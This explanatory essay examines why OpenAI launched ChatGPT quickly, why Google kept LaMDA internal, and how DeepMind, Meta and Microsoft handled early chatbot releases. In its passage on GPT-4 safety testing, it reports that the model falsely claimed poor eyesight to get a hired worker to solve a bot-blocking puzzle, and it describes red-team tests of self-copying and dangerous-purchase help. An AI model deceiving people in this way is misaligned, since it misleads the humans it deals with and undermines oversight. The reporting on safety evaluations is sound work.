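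OpenAI's executives had reason to worry about a rival's chatbot even though they expected little from their own. OpenAI was planning to release GPT-4 in the coming months, and if a rival had released a chatbot first, OpenAI could have looked like a follower. Releasing an existing chatbot as a "preview" was a way to avoid this, and OpenAI would have lost little if nobody had cared about it. The rumour probably affected when OpenAI released ChatGPT more than whether it would ever release a chatbot.

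### Learning from users and preparing the public

On the day of the release, OpenAI gave a different reason. It described ChatGPT as the latest step in its "iterative deployment", its practice since GPT-2 of applying the lessons of each release to the next. The argument for this practice is that a company cannot predict everything users will do with a model, so it is safer to find out with a weaker one.

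The launch post asked users to report harmful answers through the chat page and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for feedback. OpenAI was especially interested in harmful answers that came up in ordinary use, when nobody was trying to provoke them. Company testers are likely to miss these because they do not use the model as the public does. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, also told MIT Technology Review in March 2023 that the preview was partly an attempt to fix flaws with the public's help (Heaven, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*).

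The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, says that data from earlier models such as ChatGPT helped reduce GPT-4's tendency to make things up. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model on avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher on keeping to the information in a text it had been given. OpenAI did not say how much of the improvement came from ChatGPT's users.

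Learning from users was a real aim, and the only one of these motives that OpenAI stated publicly at the time. But it does not explain the hurry, or why a company mainly interested in safety lessons would launch without many of its safety staff noticing. Feedback also helps a company improve its product, so asking for it does not prove that the motive was caution.

The second purpose of iterative deployment is to let people get used to AI before it becomes more powerful. A year after the launch, Capital Brief's *From accident to US$86 billion startup* described the aim as gradually making the public aware of how advanced AI had become. On this view, ChatGPT prepared people for GPT-4. The launch post supports this only loosely, because its statement that OpenAI would carry the lessons into "more capable systems" is about what the company would learn, not the public. OpenAI's staff also expected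 at most 100,000 users in the first week, so they can hardly have counted on the chatbot to prepare society for more powerful AI. This purpose probably became more important in accounts of the launch after ChatGPT had reached millions of people.

### The need for users and money

OpenAI needed money. According to documents that Kahn saw, the company projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and expected to spend $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other things. Kahn reports a projected net loss of $544.5 million, but this is the sum of the three expenses, so the loss after revenue would have been closer to $515 million. OpenAI was also raising money when it launched ChatGPT, but it told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

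Little of what OpenAI did in November looks like an attempt to earn money, though a popular chatbot would have helped with investors. ChatGPT was free, and Altman said that each conversation cost "single-digit cents" in computing. The company had no paid version ready and did not invite customers to join a waiting list for one until mid-January. Lightcap recalled that its executives thought of their customers as developers and businesses. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified in the Musk case that when the company developed its GPT models, it had no sense that they could be sold. OpenAI had been selling its API since 2020, so she was probably talking about the earliest models.

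Kahn's documents forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024, with ChatGPT attracting the customers. But he published these figures eight weeks after the launch, when the chatbot was already popular. They show how OpenAI hoped to use that success, but are poor evidence of what it wanted before the launch. More generally, OpenAI's finances made the release less risky, because it had no large consumer business that an embarrassing chatbot could damage.

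### Why GPT-4 had to wait

OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months, so it was not simply releasing everything as fast as it could. The GPT-4 system card describes how the company used that time. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and disinformation, and asked them to try to make the model misbehave. It then trained the model to refuse more of the dangerous requests and had experts test it again.

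The testers found that an early version of GPT-4 gave more detailed help with planning attacks and finding illegal goods than a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry databases and a purchasing tool and asked for a compound similar to a leukaemia drug. The model found one for sale. The compound was harmless, but the same steps might work for a dangerous one.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money without human help, and found that it could not. In one task, however, the model falsely claimed to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out bots. The result was preliminary because the group did not have the final version of GPT-4 and could not train the model further for the task.

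GPT-3.5 needed less of this because much of its technology was already in use. VentureBeat reported on launch day that ChatGPT was part of a series that also included a new model for programmers. The chat page made the technology much easier to use but not much more capable. OpenAI could reasonably treat the two releases differently, even if it underestimated how much the chat page would matter.

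Caution was only one reason for the delay. By the time of its release, GPT-4 could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems than the versions the Alignment Research Center had tested, so OpenAI spent some of those months making it more capable. A shortage of chips may also have contributed to the delay. But Kahn reported in January 2023, before OpenAI had announced GPT-4, that the model was in beta testing, so the company did not make up the testing afterwards as an excuse.

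OpenAI launched ChatGPT only two weeks after the order to do so, but the underlying model had by then gone unreleased for longer than GPT-4 would. For much of that time, OpenAI did not think the chatbot was good enough to pursue. It moved quickly only when it thought a rival was about to launch. Its caution with GPT-4 may have added to the hurry, because the longer it held back its best model, the more time competitors had to release something first.

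OpenAI had also worried that releasing GPT-4 would push other developers into a race and lead them to neglect safety. It gave this "acceleration risk" as one reason for spending six months on safety work, and asked forecasters with good track records how to reduce it. They predicted that waiting another six months would help, as would launching with less publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI does not report postponing the launch in response. It wrote that recent releases, almost certainly meaning ChatGPT, had taught it the limits of a quiet launch when a new ability is easy for people to use.

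## Why did Google keep LaMDA inside the company?

Google kept LaMDA internal mainly because its executives feared that a chatbot's mistakes would damage the company's reputation. The mistakes were real, but Google released Bard to the public while it was still making them, so they don't fully explain why Google held LaMDA back. The evidence that Google was protecting its search advertising is mostly indirect. Google's leaders also underestimated how much people would want a chatbot, although two of the company's engineers had been pushing for a release since about 2020.

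### The requests to release it

The fullest account of LaMDA's early years is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business. It relies largely on unnamed people who worked on the project or knew about it. Google had been trying to build chatbots since at least 2013, when it hired the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil. The chatbot that became LaMDA began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube.

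De Freitas and a few other researchers worked on the chatbot, then called Meena, before Google published anything about it. Some colleagues were nervous about such programs because of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler. When Google described Meena in January 2020, the team also wanted to release it, even if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused. According to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, they told the team that Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness.

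Pichai had announced those seven principles in 2018, after employees protested against Google's work for the US Defense Department on software that picked out possible drone targets. The principles required AI tools to be accountable to people and "built and tested for safety". These requirements left executives a great deal of discretion over whether to release a chatbot. A chatbot that takes questions on any subject will sometimes produce something offensive or false, and a duty to test it for safety does not establish how often that is acceptable.

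Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, then joined the project. The team trained the chatbot with more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. He and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demonstration. Assistant was the helper on Google's phones and home speakers, which more than 500 million people a month used for simple tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with letting LaMDA answer questions, but executives would not open the chatbot to the public.

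When the two engineers prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI that November. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Much of this account comes from people who seem to have sympathised with the two engineers. But Google did not deny the refusals. A spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years. He also said a research prototype was far from a product people could safely use every day.

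### The disputes over Gebru and Lemoine

Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, left in late 2020 after a dispute about a paper on the risks of language models like LaMDA. She said Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining about the request in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough.

In May 2021, Google tried to show that it still took such risks seriously by promising to double the size of its AI ethics group. A week later, Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual developer conference, but Google controlled what the audience heard by playing two recorded conversations, in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. According to Fox Business, researchers had prepared these only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai.

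The second dispute began in 2022, when conversations with LaMDA convinced Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, that it was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own. He published some of the conversations in June, and Google fired him in July. The company said his claims had no merit and that he had broken its rules on employment and data security. Most experts also rejected his claims.

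Lemoine said Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. This is possible, because he had raised them internally before he went public, but he is the only named source for this account, and it makes him a large part of the reason Google held LaMDA back. Google did announce AI Test Kitchen at that conference, and later used the app for a limited trial of LaMDA. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* described how people in the trial had to choose from a few structured scenarios.

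The current and former employees who spoke to the Journal said that these disputes made executives more wary of public demonstrations. The disputes probably strengthened a policy that Google already had. They cannot have started it, because the team first asked to release Meena while Nemade was still at Google, probably before the quarrel with Gebru, and De Freitas and Shazeer had already left by the time Lemoine made his claims.

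### Fear for Google's reputation

At a company-wide meeting about a week after ChatGPT's release, one of the most popular questions from Google employees was whether the company had missed an opportunity, "considering we've had Lamda for a while" (Newsio, 2022). Pichai and Jeff Dean, head of Google's AI division, replied that the company had similar capabilities. But they said it had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Entrepreneur quotes Dean as saying that Google had to be more conservative than "a small startup".

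Google worried that a chatbot's mistakes would damage products people already trusted. Someone who saw LaMDA produce hateful nonsense might trust Google's search results less. Chatbots also state falsehoods with great confidence, which is especially awkward for a company whose main business is helping people find correct information.

All these reports of the meeting come from one CNBC story, so they count as one piece of evidence. It is good evidence because the executives were speaking to their own staff within days of ChatGPT's release. They did have a reason to describe the company as careful rather than slow, since employees had just asked whether it had missed its chance. But Nemade, who no longer worked at Google, gave the same explanation that month. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* quotes him as saying that Google "thinks a lot about how something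 can damage its reputation".

Sergey Brin (2025) said in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford University, that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", and he praised OpenAI for going ahead. Brin co-founded Google and sits on its parent company's board, so he had little to gain from calling it scared. However, he had given up his executive role in 2019 and may not have witnessed the refusals to release LaMDA.

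Google kept LaMDA away from people outside the company but used the technology where nobody would notice it, as we would expect if executives were mainly afraid of embarrassment. Dean told the meeting that Google had so far used its language models "under the covers". In search, for example, they helped Google recognise when someone might need personal help, so it could direct them to a suitable organisation.

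Google could also be expected to become bolder once another company's chatbot had got the public used to errors. TheWrap predicted this in December 2022, arguing that ChatGPT would draw criticism that would otherwise have fallen on Google and would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots. ChatGPT also made waiting embarrassing for Google, because people now asked why it had nothing similar. Google opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

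This explanation is rather flexible, since concern for reputation can account for both holding a chatbot back and rushing it out. It also doesn't explain quite as well why Google refused to let outside researchers try LaMDA, since OpenAI had shared GPT-2 with such researchers without much embarrassment. But researchers publish the faults they find, and after the dispute with Gebru, Google's executives may not have wanted more papers about the risks of their models.

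### Protecting search advertising

A chatbot that answered well could threaten Google's advertising revenue, even if it posed no risk to the company's reputation. Google earns money when people click on advertisements next to search results, and this business brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on anything. Economists call this the replacement effect, because part of the new product's sales would replace the firm's existing sales.

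Advertisements are also difficult to fit into a conversation. Another worry would have been that other websites might lose visitors if LaMDA summarised their pages. Fox Business reports that Google executives wanted any such summaries to link to their sources, partly to avoid upsetting website owners.

The US Justice Department made this argument most forcefully. It and several states had sued Google in 2020 over the payments it makes to have its search engine preset on phones and browsers. In April 2023, the department's lead lawyer, Kenneth Dintzer, told the court that technology like ChatGPT might have come out years earlier without Google's monopoly, according to The Star's *Google’s monopoly delayed innovations like ChatGPT, US DOJ says* (2023).

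The department repeated the argument at the trial that autumn. According to Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, the argument mattered because the government had to show that Google's conduct harmed consumers, and deliberately delaying a new technology would count as harm. Similar arguments had helped the government break up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s. So the department had its own reason to describe Google's caution as a way of protecting its monopoly.

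The US Department of Justice's main evidence was how quickly Google moved when Microsoft became a threat. According to its *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), Google announced Bard one day before Microsoft presented its new Bing because it knew the presentation was coming. Dintzer had earlier told the court that Google's announcement came days after Microsoft's, but the later filing correctly dates Google's to 6 February and Microsoft's to 7 February. The filing concludes that "Competitive pressure forced Google to modify its business plans."

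That is a plausible reading of February 2023, but it does not explain why Google kept LaMDA internal in the years before. A company worried about its reputation would also have hurried once its main rival in search had a chatbot. The passage on Bard cites testimony about dates and about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, but no document in which anyone at Google proposes holding LaMDA back to protect advertising.

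The filing quotes internal emails about money and the quality of search. In 2018, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior advertising executive, told a colleague in finance that engineers were leaving because they thought Google paid "lip service to the user experience" while it squeezed out revenue. In 2019, Ben Gomes, who ran search, worried that it was "getting too close to the money". According to the filing, Google also spent millions of dollars on new search features in Europe when it had to start offering phone users there a choice of search engines. These examples make it more plausible that Google would improve search faster under pressure, and that revenue influenced its decisions. But the emails are older than LaMDA and concern other products.

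To show that Google had a monopoly in search, the department also argued that AI chatbots were not a reasonable substitute for a search engine, which fit awkwardly with another part of its case. No witness at the trial testified that chatbots threatened search engines in the near term. Google's executives might still have feared that chatbots would become a threat, but the department's argument makes it harder to claim that LaMDA was an obvious danger to advertising in 2020 or 2021.

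Advertising was probably not the decisive reason Google kept LaMDA inside the company, because Google also withheld it where little advertising was at stake. It turned down a request to give outside researchers access, which would have had almost no effect on ad clicks. It also kept LaMDA out of the public version of Assistant, which people used more for weather reports and appointments than for the kind of search that attracts advertisers.

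Google was also trying out the technology in search itself. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, said the company had been demonstrating search products with AI-written answers internally since early 2022. They were meant partly for questions with no single right answer, where a list of links might not be enough. These demonstrations show that Google was willing to consider changing search, but it may still have been in no hurry to replace its best product and wanted a replacement ready in case a rival moved first.

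Google remained careful with search after releasing Bard. In October 2023, its AI-written search answers were available only in the United States, India and Japan, and only to people who opted in. Either a wish to protect its advertising or a fear of putting false answers into its most trusted product could explain this caution. Advertising probably made Google less eager to release a chatbot, but was probably not the main reason the company turned down De Freitas and Shazeer.

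### An unready product

Pichai gave a more technical explanation in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He said Google had no version of LaMDA that had been through the full RLHF process, the training on human ratings that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The version he saw was "a lot more toxic", and Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". He added that years of measuring the quality of search results had perhaps given the company a higher standard for releases.

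Raghavan, by then in charge of search, had said much the same under oath in October 2023. He testified that Google thought it was "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology because of "concerns about factuality and toxicity". The toxicity argument therefore predates Pichai's 2026 remarks, which came after Google had caught up with its rivals. But Raghavan was defending Google against the claim that it had held back to protect its monopoly, and responsible caution was the obvious defence. Alba and Nylen point out that his modest account of Google's AI also contradicted what the company was telling investors.

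Pichai's point about RLHF is probably accurate, but LaMDA did learn from human judgements in a different way, which Google described in a January 2022 paper. People marked sample replies for quality and safety, and the model learned to predict those marks. LaMDA then used its predictions to discard draft replies that scored low on safety and choose among the rest. RLHF would have used such scores to change the model itself.

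Google could also have started RLHF earlier if it had wanted to release LaMDA. Preparing a chatbot for the public takes time and many paid raters, and a company with no plans for a release has less reason to do it. Google's reluctance to release LaMDA may therefore have been part of the reason the company had no finished version, as well as a result of not having one.

People who used tools built on LaMDA told the Journal that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Reid compared such models to a child who thinks they have to give an answer and so makes up a plausible one. Verdict reported that a witness defending Google at the antitrust trial said the technology "makes mistakes" and "That's why we've been hesitant to put it forward."

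But if these faults had kept LaMDA inside the company, we would expect Google to have waited until it had fixed them. Bard opened 111 days after ChatGPT, still running on a version of LaMDA. Google may have done a lot of training in those months, but it came close to admitting that it had lowered its standard. Shortly before the launch, it told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

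Google had still not solved the problem of false answers when it released Bard. The chatbot gave a wrong answer when Google presented it in February. Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn't Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023) reported that Reid acknowledged the error at the trial but denied that the company had rushed. Raghavan testified in October, seven months after Bard opened, that "the magic isn't quite there yet".

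Later events offer Pichai better support. In December 2022, Lemoine predicted that Google would release LaMDA if ChatGPT became a real threat, and that LaMDA would "smoke ChatGPT". He was right that Google would react, but Google soon replaced LaMDA with PaLM 2, which suggests that LaMDA was not as far ahead as its admirers believed.

Google considered LaMDA unready for the public until ChatGPT came out, then lowered its standard and accepted a release with a waiting list. The earlier standard was high largely because of Google's size and good reputation, the reasons Pichai and Dean gave staff in 2022. A start-up with the same model might well have released it sooner.

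Pichai was imprecise about some dates in the interview. He said Google launched AI Test Kitchen at its 2022 conference, but it only announced the app there, and outsiders couldn't use LaMDA until August. He also said Google "probably shipped that nine months later or something like that", but didn't make clear from when. Nine months is about the time between Lemoine going public and Bard opening, but longer than the gap between ChatGPT and Bard, even counting to the day Google dropped the waiting list. Pichai had just mentioned "the multiverse", so he may have been imagining what Google would have done if OpenAI had not gone first.

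### A demand that Google did not see

Pichai also suggested that Google missed a sign of how useful language models were becoming. He said OpenAI was "lucky" to see its models used for programming through GitHub, probably meaning GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub had built on an OpenAI model. He thought the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and later GPT-4 was easier to notice in code than in ordinary text. A company that saw only the text could have underestimated how fast the models were improving.

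Google was also busy using Transformers to improve search. Pichai said the company had adopted them there straight away, in models called BERT and MUM that helped it understand queries and web pages, and he credited them with some of the biggest improvements in search quality. Executives who saw these results may have thought of language models mainly as a component of search. Brin said that Google "didn't take it all that seriously" after its researchers published the Transformer paper in 2017, and that it invested too little in computing power.

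Dean's remarks at the December 2022 meeting also suggest that he had learned something from ChatGPT. Before turning to the problems, he said that answering people in conversation "really strikes a need that people seem to have", according to 9to5Google (2022).

But De Freitas and Shazeer did see the demand and argued for a release, telling colleagues that chatbots like theirs would revolutionise how people searched the internet and used computers. Pichai had shown LaMDA on stage and tried to keep both engineers from leaving, and in 2026 he said that Google had "conceived the product, which is ChatGPT". Google's leaders had therefore heard the case for a chatbot, but they didn't realise how many people would want one that still made mistakes.

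Pichai defended keeping LaMDA inside the company by arguing that the demand for a chatbot had not been obvious to OpenAI either. He pointed to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, which he said it had made "probably a couple of months before" releasing ChatGPT. He was wrong about the date, since the Microsoft investment closest to the release came about two months after it, but he was right that OpenAI did not expect a great success.

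Google and OpenAI both underestimated the demand for a chatbot. Google's low expectations help explain why nobody at the top of the company overruled the objections to releasing LaMDA, since a chatbot that seemed likely to attract only a modest audience was hardly worth a scandal. OpenAI, unlike Google, had no search engine whose reputation a bad chatbot could damage.

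## How did parent companies and partners affect DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft?

OpenAI decided for itself when to release ChatGPT, although it depended on Microsoft for money and chips. Researchers at DeepMind and Meta worked for companies that already had billions of users and reputations to protect. DeepMind never released its early language models to the public, but Meta still put a chatbot of GPT-3's size on a web page almost four months before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 even though OpenAI had reportedly warned it of the risks.

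### How an owner can affect a release

An owner that pays for a laboratory's chips and staff can stop a project by refusing to fund it. This funding can also slow releases, because a laboratory whose costs are covered doesn't have to find customers. Once a model exists, the owner's lawyers and brand managers may delay its release, since any embarrassment could hurt the reputation of the owner's other products.

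Large companies often have more than one AI team. The teams may build similar systems without sharing much, and the owner eventually has to decide which to back. The owner also decides which products get a model, which matters a great deal to a research laboratory with no popular website or app of its own. A partner such as Microsoft can make these decisions for OpenAI only as far as their contracts allow.

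If a finished model stays closed, outsiders can rarely tell whether the owner refused to release it or the laboratory never asked.

The table lists the models discussed below. The dates for Tay and for Meta's models are those generally reported.

| Model | Developer | First made known | Who could use it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Microsoft | 23 March 2016 | Anyone on Twitter | Withdrawn within a day |
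| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | Nobody outside | Never opened |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | Nobody outside | Never opened |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | 5 August 2022 | Adults in the US | Stayed online despite offensive replies |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | Nobody outside | Private test considered for 2023 |
| Galactica | Meta | 15 November 2022 | Anyone | Web page withdrawn after three days |
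| Bing Chat | Microsoft | 7 February 2023 | People admitted from a waiting list | Chats shortened that month |
| LLaMA | Meta | 24 February 2023 | Researchers who applied | Weights leaked about a week later |

### DeepMind and its closed models

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 for about $500 million. According to TIME, the founders wanted talent and computing power that they could not otherwise afford. In an interview TIME published in January 2023, chief executive Demis Hassabis said he had turned down a higher offer from Facebook, partly because Google accepted DeepMind's ethical "red lines".

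The sale to Google gave DeepMind the chips to train Gopher. DeepMind never let the public use the model, so its release lag has no end date. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, 27 months after DeepMind finished Gopher. Chinchilla, a smaller model that DeepMind trained on more text, performed better than Gopher, but DeepMind didn't release it to the public either.

Sparrow was the closest DeepMind came to ChatGPT. DeepMind built it on Chinchilla and described it in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT opened. DeepMind trained it with RLHF, using the judgements of people who chose between its replies and tried to make it break 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human. Sparrow could also search the web and quote what it found. In DeepMind's tests, its answers to factual questions were plausible and supported by evidence 78% of the time. People trying to trick it still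 got it to break a rule 8% of the time, so it was a promising research system but not obviously ready for millions of users.

A few weeks before ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told TIME that he advocated "not moving fast and breaking things", and compared some AI developers to experimenters who didn't realise they were holding dangerous material. The date comes from Perrigo (2025), who conducted the interview, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Hassabis was therefore arguing for caution before a rival's success could have given him a reason to make excuses.

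Hassabis gave a more practical reason at the World Economic Forum in January 2023. In *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, Fulterer (2023) asked him whether he was under pressure to answer ChatGPT quickly. Hassabis replied that chatbots still gave wrong answers, which mattered for medical advice but not much for entertainment, and that nobody could fully test a system that learns. He also said that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised him and that, as a researcher, he was a little disappointed that the best results came simply from using more computing power and data.

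These remarks suggest that DeepMind's own priorities held Sparrow back at least as much as Google did. DeepMind was famous for beating a champion at the board game Go and for predicting the shapes of proteins. In the summer of 2022, it announced predicted structures for nearly all known proteins and made the technology behind them freely available. So its owner let it give away valuable work, at least when that work could not produce insulting text.

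TIME reported that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow in 2023 and was taking its time to add features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. The published version of Sparrow could already cite sources, so DeepMind presumably wanted to make this feature more reliable. On 2 March, Axios still expected a wider release that year (*AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*, 2023), but DeepMind never opened Sparrow to the public.

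Out of caution, DeepMind kept its chatbot from the public, but it was less strict about publishing research that could help others build stronger models. Hassabis told TIME that an internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing the Chinchilla paper would be unethical. DeepMind published it, partly because other people already knew about the effect it described. This left rivals free to use DeepMind's methods.

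DeepMind also spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, through a legal structure that would prevent any single company from controlling its AI. Alphabet, the parent company of both, ended the talks in 2021. Independence would not necessarily have led DeepMind to release Sparrow sooner, because Hassabis wanted the whole industry to be more careful and DeepMind would have been freer to resist commercial pressure.

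There is no public evidence that Alphabet vetoed a release of Sparrow. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, chaired its ethics committee, which referred disagreements to DeepMind's own executives. When TIME asked what would happen if those executives disagreed with Alphabet's executives, she said, "We haven't had that issue yet." But she and Hassabis were speaking publicly about their own employer, so they might not have mentioned a veto if there had been one.

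The separation between Google's laboratories probably mattered more. Google ran DeepMind as a separate company alongside its own team, Google Brain, and TechYes notes that the two did not necessarily focus on the same things. By September 2022, DeepMind had used RLHF on Sparrow, a step Pichai says LaMDA still lacked. A single laboratory might have applied that experience to LaMDA earlier.

Google also had to choose which laboratory's model to offer the public. In an article dated 6 February 2023, Fulterer wrote that it was now up to Hassabis and his staff to release a competitor to ChatGPT. That same day, Google announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA rather than a DeepMind model.

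In a May 2026 interview reported by PPC Land (2026), Pichai agreed that Google's structure had been a problem, saying the company had all the underlying technology but was not organised to move as fast as it needed to. He merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, after ChatGPT's success, and, according to TIME, put Hassabis in charge. Pichai compared the merger to telling Stanford and MIT to form a single department.

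Two weeks after the merger, Hassabis said that DeepMind's current priority was to put AI into more products, according to Fortune (2023). He still promised to be cautious and scientific. His role had apparently changed more than his opinions, which is some of the best evidence that an owner can speed up a laboratory.

### Why Meta could release early without winning

Meta's AI researchers also worked for a rich company funded by advertising, but they released models to the public much more readily. On 5 August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on the 175-billion-parameter version of OPT, to any adult in the United States, with no waiting list. If a release in one country counts as public, Meta released a chatbot based on a very large model before either Character.AI or OpenAI did.

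Users soon got BlenderBot 3 to insult Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and to repeat false claims about the 2020 US election. Meta kept it online, arguing that researchers needed public demonstrations to find and fix such faults. OpenAI made much the same argument about ChatGPT that November.

But BlenderBot 3 never attracted an audience like ChatGPT's. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that it was boring because Meta had made it safe. For example, it would change the subject if someone brought up religion. By his account, Meta's concern for its reputation made the chatbot less appealing but did not delay its release.

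But LeCun was explaining his own company's disappointment, and there is a simpler reason for it. Meta had trained BlenderBot 3 mainly to make conversation, whereas people could ask ChatGPT to draft a letter or fix a computer program. BlenderBot 3 was also not a frontier model, since it was about the same size as the two-year-old GPT-3, and Google had already trained the much larger PaLM.

Meta trained its next model, Galactica, on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works, and suggested that scientists could use it to summarise research or write encyclopedia articles. Users quickly found that it also wrote falsehoods in a convincing academic style, including a history of bears in space. Meta opened a demonstration of Galactica on 15 November 2022 and took it down on 17 November, though the model's weights remained available.

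ChatGPT launched 13 days later and also made things up, but OpenAI kept it online. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for scientific work, where invented facts and references are especially harmful. OpenAI promised much less by calling ChatGPT a research preview, and ChatGPT was good enough at other tasks that many users forgave its mistakes. Meta also had a long record of controversies over false information on Facebook. LeCun said in January that both Google and Meta had a lot to lose by releasing systems that made things up.

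In February 2023, Meta was more careful with LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It considered applications for the weights one by one and allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, somebody leaked the weights online, which in practice made them available to the public.

Following Chinchilla's approach, Meta trained the largest version on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula for training compute, this took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.7 times as much as GPT-3. Meta reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version did better than GPT-3 on most tests. That version needed about a thirteenth as much computing power as GPT-3 to generate each token, which meant far more people could afford to run it.

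Publishing weights costs a company less if it does not sell access to its models. OpenAI earned money from its API, and customers who could download GPT-3 would have had less reason to pay for it. Meta had no such sales to lose. People who downloaded LLaMA paid for the chips to run it, so Meta could reach many users without building a service for them. Outside programmers might also improve the model or write software that Meta could use.

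Zuckerberg made this argument in 2024, when he wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business. By then Meta had already adopted the policy he was defending, but the restrictions on LLaMA suggest that the company was less sure of it in February 2023. A drawback of the policy was that other companies could earn money from Meta's work. In October 2023, Microsoft (2023) described hosting Llama 2, Meta's next family of models, on its own platform.

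Open weights were also a poor way to reach ordinary people, who would not download a model and set up hardware to run it. Meta could have reached them through Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, but it did not start adding a general assistant to those apps until September 2023. Its researchers could publish early because they were not changing the company's main products, which is also why their work did not become a successful product.

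### Microsoft from Tay to Bing Chat

Microsoft had learned how badly a public release could go wrong when it put Tay, a chatbot with the personality of a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was much simpler than a large language model. It learned partly from users' messages and would repeat phrases on request, so users found it easy to manipulate. Microsoft shut it down within a day and apologised. Tay's failure also worried Google's staff.

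Microsoft tested its next major chatbot in public in India before announcing it. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that people there were trying out a Bing chatbot called "Sidney" in November 2022, and that it already had problems similar to the later version's. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, places the test shortly after ChatGPT came out. But ChatGPT opened on the last day of November, so if both articles are right about the month, the Indian test almost certainly began first. Microsoft has said it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models.

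The test matters because of the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that Microsoft and OpenAI used to review powerful models. Microsoft described the board's process in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or built into a product. Their staff then documented the model's risks, including the results of attempts to make it misbehave. After the board's review, Microsoft checked the finished product separately.

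The paper gives GPT-4 as an example of a model the board reviewed, but does not give the date of the review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in June 2024 that Microsoft had run the test in India without the board's approval. He had heard this from others. Some OpenAI staff believed the test had used GPT-4. Microsoft first denied that it had used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that small trials had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

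The test also came up in accounts of Altman's removal in 2023. Windows Central relayed a report that Altman had an opportunity to tell OpenAI's directors about the test but did not. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. Microsoft's admission still shows that it could test a partner's unreleased model on the public without the review the two companies had agreed on.

OpenAI reportedly tried to slow Microsoft down as well. It warned Microsoft of the risks of putting the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal story. Microsoft presented Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 anyway.

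Users soon reported wrong answers and, in long conversations, aggressive or disturbing ones. Microsoft responded by limiting each chat to five turns. In its paper, Microsoft lists limits on chat length among its safety measures, along with content filters, links to sources and a gradual release. It also says experts tested the chatbot many times before the preview. Those tests may have caught other problems, but Microsoft introduced the limit only after the public had found the problem with long chats.

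### Whether OpenAI protected Microsoft's name

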